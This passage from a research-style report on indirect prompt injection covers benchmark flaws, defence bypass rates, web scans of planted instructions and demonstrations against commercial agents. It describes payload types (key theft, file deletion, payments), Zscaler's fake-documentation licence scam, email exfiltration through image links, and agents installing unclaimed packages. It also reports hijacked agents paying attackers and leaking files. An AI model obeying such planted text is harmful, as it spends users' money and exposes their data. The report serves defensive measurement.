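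AgentDojo also sometimes marks a finished task as a failure. When a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an extra message makes the agent fail even if the right one arrived. After the researchers corrected both kinds of fault, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The test itself therefore causes some of the disruption that AgentDojo attributes to injections. Overwriting could also raise the attack success rate, since it leaves the agent little on the page to act on except the payload, but these figures don't measure that.

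Agent Security Bench has another scoring fault besides the forced attack tools described earlier. It counts the user's task as complete if the agent called certain tools, without checking the order of the calls or their results. Llama 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

Old wording can also weaken an injection. InjecAgent's reinforced instructions worked well on GPT-4, but on GPT-4o they succeeded less often than its plain ones (3.8% against 8.3%). This is probably because the reinforced instructions look too obviously malicious, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest.

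Weak attacks make defences look better than they are. To show this, the researchers attacked two defences in AgentDojo's Slack workplace in three stages, moving on only when a stage failed. They first used an existing AgentDojo template, then seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless, trustworthy metadata, and finally a language model that had information about the defence and revised its payload up to ten times.

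| Defence | Existing template | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injections, and its developers reported that 0.47% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed the Sanitizer, which rewrites each tool result without the suspicious parts. It stopped every attack in the standard test.

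For an attacker who can't watch the agent, the disguised templates matter more than the adaptive stage because they need no feedback and account for most of PromptArmor's failures. But a case could count as hijacked after several different templates had been tried, so the 64.0% overstates how often one planted text would succeed.

*AgentDyn* (2026) addresses another weakness of benchmarks, that their user tasks may be too predictable. Its tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub, and daily life, and they force the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. The 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals combine into 560 test cases.

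This design exposes defences that only work when the agent can plan ahead. *AutoDojo* (2026), which also uses these tasks, gives an example from the AgentDyn results. CaMeL, a defence that runs the agent's plan under strict rules about what data may go where, had an attack success rate of zero with every model tested. The agents also completed none of the users' tasks, so this result doesn't show that CaMeL can protect a working agent.

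*AutoDojo* also classes 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, 30 as leaving some details for the agent to find, and 12 as leaving the action itself open. Open requests probably suit a generic payload better, because the user already expects the agent to take directions from the content. The attackers' goals, however, are still fitted to the agent. AgentDyn uses simple goals to ensure agents can carry them out, and each case pairs a goal with a task from the same group of tools.

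### What the rates mean for a blind attacker

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much. They would need to find out separately which tools an agent has, or the ID of the email they want it to change. Anthropic likewise says of its adaptive tests that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

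The contest conditions favoured the attacker in most ways. Participants knew the task, the agent had the tool, the payload was sure to reach the agent, and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their filters. Participants also saw how the agent responded and could revise the text.

The 0.5% average includes all the failed drafts, so someone who practises in private and then posts the best version should do better. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was higher for attacks that had been more heavily selected. It was 0.5% over all contest attempts, 4.7% for the strong attacks in the benchmark that The Decoder describes, and about 50% or more for attacks that had already worked on Opus in the same scenario. The requirement to stay hidden also lowers the contest's figure, by a factor of about four on this model.

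An attacker who doesn't know an agent's task or tools can only test payloads on practice agents before choosing one. None of the contest results measures how often a payload that succeeds on practice agents also succeeds on unknown tasks and tools. The reruns kept the task and goal fixed, and the universal attacks were reported without a count of failures.

The single-attempt results from the later round are a more useful starting point, since they concern finished payloads that nobody adapted to the model in question. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page, and one in five has the tool that the attacker's goal requires. At the measured rates, the expected number of hijacked agents would be

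10,000 × 0.20 × 0.031 = 62 with GPT-5.6 Sol

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.002 = 4 with Claude Opus 5

The true numbers would probably be lower, because a blind attacker, unlike the participants who wrote those payloads, could not see the scenario or fit the wording and goal to each agent's work. Safeguards in the finished product could reduce them further. Four hijacked agents may still be enough for an attacker who pays almost nothing to post a comment and needs only one of them to hold something valuable.

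## Generic injections on the open web and in deployed products

The estimates of 62 and four hijacked agents assumed that 10,000 agents read the page and that one in five had the right tool. Researchers seldom know either figure for a real page. They can search the web for planted instructions, test them on their own agents, and look for weaknesses in products. Their web scans have turned up thousands of injections, most of them jokes or attempts to control how AI systems use a site, but the researchers don't identify any agent other than their own that obeyed one.

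### What the scans found

Most scans use Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages every month. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles that only quote such phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

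The true figure is probably higher. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and other languages, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. The archive would also miss text that a site shows only to AI agents.

To collect more examples, Khodayari and colleagues searched Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, but far fewer people may have written them, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One template, an instruction to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the hosts. Another, an instruction to send the user to a particular website, appears 1,262 times on a single host.

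In the Common Crawl sample, site operators planted 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% (220 injections) were in comments and similar posts. Attackers like the one in WASP, who can only add posts and comments to someone else's site, are therefore rare in this archive. They could be more common on social media, most of which Common Crawl omits.

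Google searched several monthly archives in the same way. According to Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Most of the injections it found came from individual site owners who seemed to be joking or experimenting, and few used the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

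*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) covers the technical information that a server sends with each page but browsers don't display. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells protection for agents. Her team searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 archive, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers only pointed to another resource. Thirty sites sent injections, and 22 of those sent pranks.

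Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on more than 1,600 hosts. This doesn't contradict the lower figure, because most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, and 1,017 of them used the same header field. A header reaches the model only if the agent's tool for fetching pages passes it on. Developers can prevent this by having the tool remove headers the agent doesn't need.

Files written for AI agents contain even fewer injections. Many sites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of them. Ten matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at the model, and only four of those were real injections, as Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* reports. People had planted all four to make a point.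 Signals Corps found two injection attempts in the files of 113,457 sites.

### What the planted text asks for

Google and the security company Forcepoint published collections of planted text in April 2026. Google sorted its examples by purpose, and Sewani described Forcepoint's one by one in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. These collections and the study by Khodayari and colleagues show which payloads assume particular tools.

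| Purpose | Examples | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Return random numbers, or change tone | Only the ability to reply |
| Search manipulation | Praise a business, or treat a page as the authority on a topic | Only the ability to reply, but the user has to act on the answer |
| Blocking | Refuse to use the page for copyright reasons, or open a page that never finishes loading | Only the ability to reply for the refusal, and a tool for opening links for the endless page |
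| Data theft | Send a secret key, or reveal the system prompt | Access to the secret and a way to pass it on |
| Destruction | Delete files or database tables | A command line or access to the database |
| Payment fraud | Send $5,000 through PayPal, or donate through a payment link | A payment tool, or a browser logged in to a payment account |

Payloads that need tools are rare. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 157 were meant to make an AI reader run a command and 13 to steal data, about 1% in total. More than half (8,469, or 55%) were meant to produce nonsense or otherwise corrupted output. About 27% were meant to protect personal information or copyright, 20% to expose AI bots (for example, by getting any AI reader to include a certain word in its response), and 10% to promote a product, website or job candidate. These groups overlap because one injection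 can have several purposes.

Most planted instructions call for something any language model can do, so they don't depend on which tools an agent has. This probably wasn't deliberate, since someone who wants to annoy a crawler, or keep it from copying a biography, has no reason to ask for a bank transfer.

Five of Forcepoint's ten payloads are instructions to do more than reply: hand over a secret key, visit a site's administration page, delete files, send a PayPal payment or donate. Sewani considers the PayPal payload ready to use in an attack because it specifies the amount, the address and the steps. But he doesn't show that any agent obeyed it, and his reading of the writers' intent is sometimes doubtful. The payload that requests a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the solution to a hacking puzzle, so the page may be part of a game.

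Sewani also found similar wording on several sites and took it as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### How models respond to the planted text

Most injections on the open web use crude wrappers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of them try to replace the model's task outright. GPT-5 mostly ignored this kind of coercive wording in tests by Hofer and colleagues.

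To measure how often models follow these injections, the researchers picked 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models followed it in 4.2% of runs, and closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, in 0.6%.

Models also followed the injection more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of runs) than as HTML code (1.1%). Most of these injections are invisible to human visitors, and converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows they are hidden. With the full server response, the rate was only 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still followed it.

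None of the models in this test had tools, so the rates measure how often a summary changed, not how often an agent would delete a file or make a payment. The test also gave every distinct text equal weight, but an agent on the web would encounter the common templates far more often than the rare ones.

Andrews tested complete agents, but on a very small scale. Three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found her team's test headers and by default did not act on them. But the agent followed the headers in seven of the nine runs where the user had asked it to do whatever the site directed. Nine runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that an ordinary-sounding user request can lead the agent to follow headers it would not act on by default.

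### Zscaler's two campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two live campaigns that were much more serious than pranks. Zscaler sells security products, and its researchers tested both campaigns on an agent they had built.

The first campaign aimed to collect small payments from agents doing programming work:

1. The attacker set up a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library, and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly when someone looked for that library.
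2. Hidden text on the page, and structured data meant for search engines, presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error.
3. The page offered two ways to pay, a card payment link and a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.
4. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake licence key, so the purchase appeared to have worked.

The attacker didn't know who the users were or exactly what they had asked for. But an agent that finds this page is probably trying to install the library, so the attacker could present the payment as a required step. This is the exploitative framing that worked on GPT-5. The attacker made it fit the agent's likely task by controlling which searches led to the page.

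The attacker couldn't control whether the agent was able to pay, but offering two payment methods somewhat raises the share of agents that can. The page also displays the payment options to human visitors, so an agent without a payment tool might still pass the request on to its user.

Zscaler linked the campaign to ten GitHub repositories that point to similar websites. According to SC Media, the attacker used these sites to ask agents to pay for things such as market analyses and copyright settlements. The attacker made a separate site for each kind of task instead of writing one payload for every task.

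The researchers gave their agent tools for browsing and payment, set no spending limit, and told it to operate independently. They ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest model to hijack in the Gray Swan contest.

The 15% figure is the share of models that paid, not the chance that an agent will pay. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. If it ran each only once, a model that pays in one run out of ten would usually have been counted as not paying. But many real agents have no payment tool or need the user's approval to spend money. A spending limit would be a weaker safeguard, since it would stop a $5,000 transfer but probably not a $3 one.

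In the second campaign, the attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. The attacker used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first in answers to questions about DeBank. This payload needs no tools, since an agent that accepts it could send its user to the fraudulent site in its answer.

Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the same 26 models which addresses they could trust for DeBank. The answer depended on what else the models had to compare:

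| Material given to the model | Models that trusted the false site |
|---|---|
| The false site and the official DeBank site | None |
| The false site and other sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The false site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GPT-5.4 made the mistake only when it had more sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it only when it had fewer. Because only one model failed in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference. The result with the official site is more useful because it suggests a simple fix. An agent could look up a company's known address before judging an unfamiliar one, so that it has something to check it against.

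Zscaler writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but it doesn't report any agent paying outside its own environment. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks.

Later accounts have nevertheless described the attempt as a successful fraud. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim.

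### Demonstrations against products

Researchers have shown more directly that planted content can hijack commercial assistants. In most of these demonstrations, the attacker knew which assistant would read the payload, and so roughly which tools the assistant had, but didn't need to know the user's exact request.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. According to the security blog Hive Security, the attacker only had to send an email, which the user did not need to open. If a routine mailbox summary or any other request led Copilot to read the email, the email could make it send files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams to the attacker.

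EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, although Hive Security describes it as though it had happened to a real user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Rehberger's later attacks on Copilot's memory were also demonstrations.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can act in the user's accounts. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that the assistant could follow instructions in a web page while summarising it. Willison, a software developer who writes about such attacks, points out that users logged in to their bank or email could therefore lose money or private data by asking for a summary of a Reddit post. In another demonstration, Brave hid instructions in an image as text too faint for people to see. A user pasted a screenshot of the image into Comet and asked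 who the author was, and the assistant followed the hidden instructions.

Neither request is related to the attacker's goal. The payload needs only an assistant that reads the page and has access to the user's accounts, and almost everyone who uses this kind of browser has one. The same payload would have no effect on an agent that reads the page in an isolated browser with no accounts.

Some demonstrations also show how attackers can steal data through an agent that has no obvious tool for sending it to them. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email its own user without approval. Although such a message stayed in the user's mailbox, it could contain an image stored on the attacker's server. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image and could pass data to the attacker in the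 image's address.

The data could include OneDrive download links that work without another login. The attack needed an agent that could read files and write to its own user, as many office assistants can. Blocking external images in the agent's messages would close this route, as would requiring approval for every message.

Willison also shared a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork leaked files even though, by default, it could contact only permitted addresses. Such limits reduce what a blind attacker can do only if the attacker can't receive data through a permitted address.

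These cases differ from tests on software that researchers build for the purpose. For example, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an email summariser with no safeguards in Forcepoint's laboratory. The attack succeeded in every run, which shows what an unprotected model may do, but not how often the attack would work on a product whose developer has added filters and permissions.

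### Agents that installed unclaimed packages

Pandex, a security startup, found a way to observe other companies' agents at work. Software documentation often includes commands that install a package by name. If the name has lapsed or was never registered, a stranger can register it and decide what the command installs. This differs slightly from an injection because the attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction that the software's vendor has already published.

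TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 8,265 files written for AI agents, on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and other major companies. Other reports give slightly different counts. Files on 120 sites mentioned packages or web addresses that anyone could claim. The researchers registered some of these names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run.

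The first contact from a Fortune 500 company's network came in less than an hour, followed by a few dozen from other companies. According to Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), later analysis showed that agents based on Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes took part in the installations.

Pandex also tested models directly with a one-sentence request to build a project using a vendor's documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the test package at least 90% of the time, and that Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30% of the time. These rates are far higher than developers' own tests show for prompt injections. The difference makes sense because the instruction was on the vendor's own site, contained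 nothing suspicious, and was part of what the user had asked for.

The attacker in this case doesn't know the user's request in advance, but anyone who follows the vendor's documentation probably wants to install the software. The agent can probably install it, because coding agents generally have a command line. The instructions in the documentation therefore already suit the likely task and tools.

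At least one stranger had exploited the same weakness before Pandex did. The documentation of Clerk, a company that provides login systems, included an instruction for agents to run a package that did not exist, and someone had registered the name and uploaded malware. Clerk corrected the documentation after the researchers warned it. It said that agents which already had the command from its own software were safe, but that others could have installed the malware. This shows that someone prepared a real attack, but not that any agent did so.

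Vendors can remove this danger by checking that every package in their documentation exists and belongs to them. Companies that run agents can restrict them to installing approved packages, or require a person to confirm each new one.

### Why page counts give no hijack rate

The scans count pages, and tests such as Zscaler's give some idea of how often an agent with the right tools carries out the attacker's goal. Calculating a hijack rate also requires knowing how many agents open each page and what share of them have suitable tools. Nobody has published either figure for most planted pages.

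Some pages probably have no AI readers. Search Engine Journal's *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows* reports an analysis of traffic to 137,000 domains in May 2026. About 38,000 of them had a valid llms.txt file, but only about 1,100 of those files received any requests that month. Coding agents made 10% of the requests, and bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions made 1%. If all 38,000 files had contained an injection, about 97% of the injections would have gone unread that month.

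The results from Khodayari and colleagues allow a rough calculation for an agent that reads pages at random. It would meet a recognisable injection on about one page in 124,000. If it followed injections as often as the closed models in their test (5 of 800 runs), it would obey one about once in

124,000 × (800 / 5) ≈ 20 million pages

Most of the injections the agent obeyed would be pranks or attempts to block it. The estimate leaves out injections that the search missed, and it assumes that the agent has the tools each goal requires.

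However, agents don't choose pages at random, and a capable attacker can exploit this. The first attacker Zscaler described targeted particular searches, so a handful of pages could reach more suitable agents than thousands of joke injections on neglected websites. But Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular domains, where a page is likely to have more visitors.

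Planted text also tends to stay in place. Of the pages with injections for which a copy from a year earlier could be found, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. A page with only a few AI visitors a month can still get many over several years, and later visitors may have tools that earlier ones lacked.

The lack of confirmed victims in these reports is not strong evidence that there are none. An agent that pays $3 for a useless licence leaves only a small charge with a plausible explanation. Xakep notes that an agent installing a malicious package looks to security software like a trusted program downloading from a trusted source. To confirm a hijack, an investigator needs the agent's record of what it read and did, and few companies publish such records.

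People who run traps for AI agents could fill part of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as traps, mostly with instructions for an agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes AgentPwn, a research site whose header contains an instruction for agents to run a legitimate security scanner. The owner of such a site can log how many visitors received the instruction and how many acted on it.

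To calculate a hijack rate from those logs, the owner would also have to identify which visitors were agents with the necessary tools. Many visitors are not such agents. In the Ahrefs data, 12% of requests for llms.txt files came from tools that audit, scan or study those files, and the largest research crawler among these tools was a self-described survey of prompt injection.
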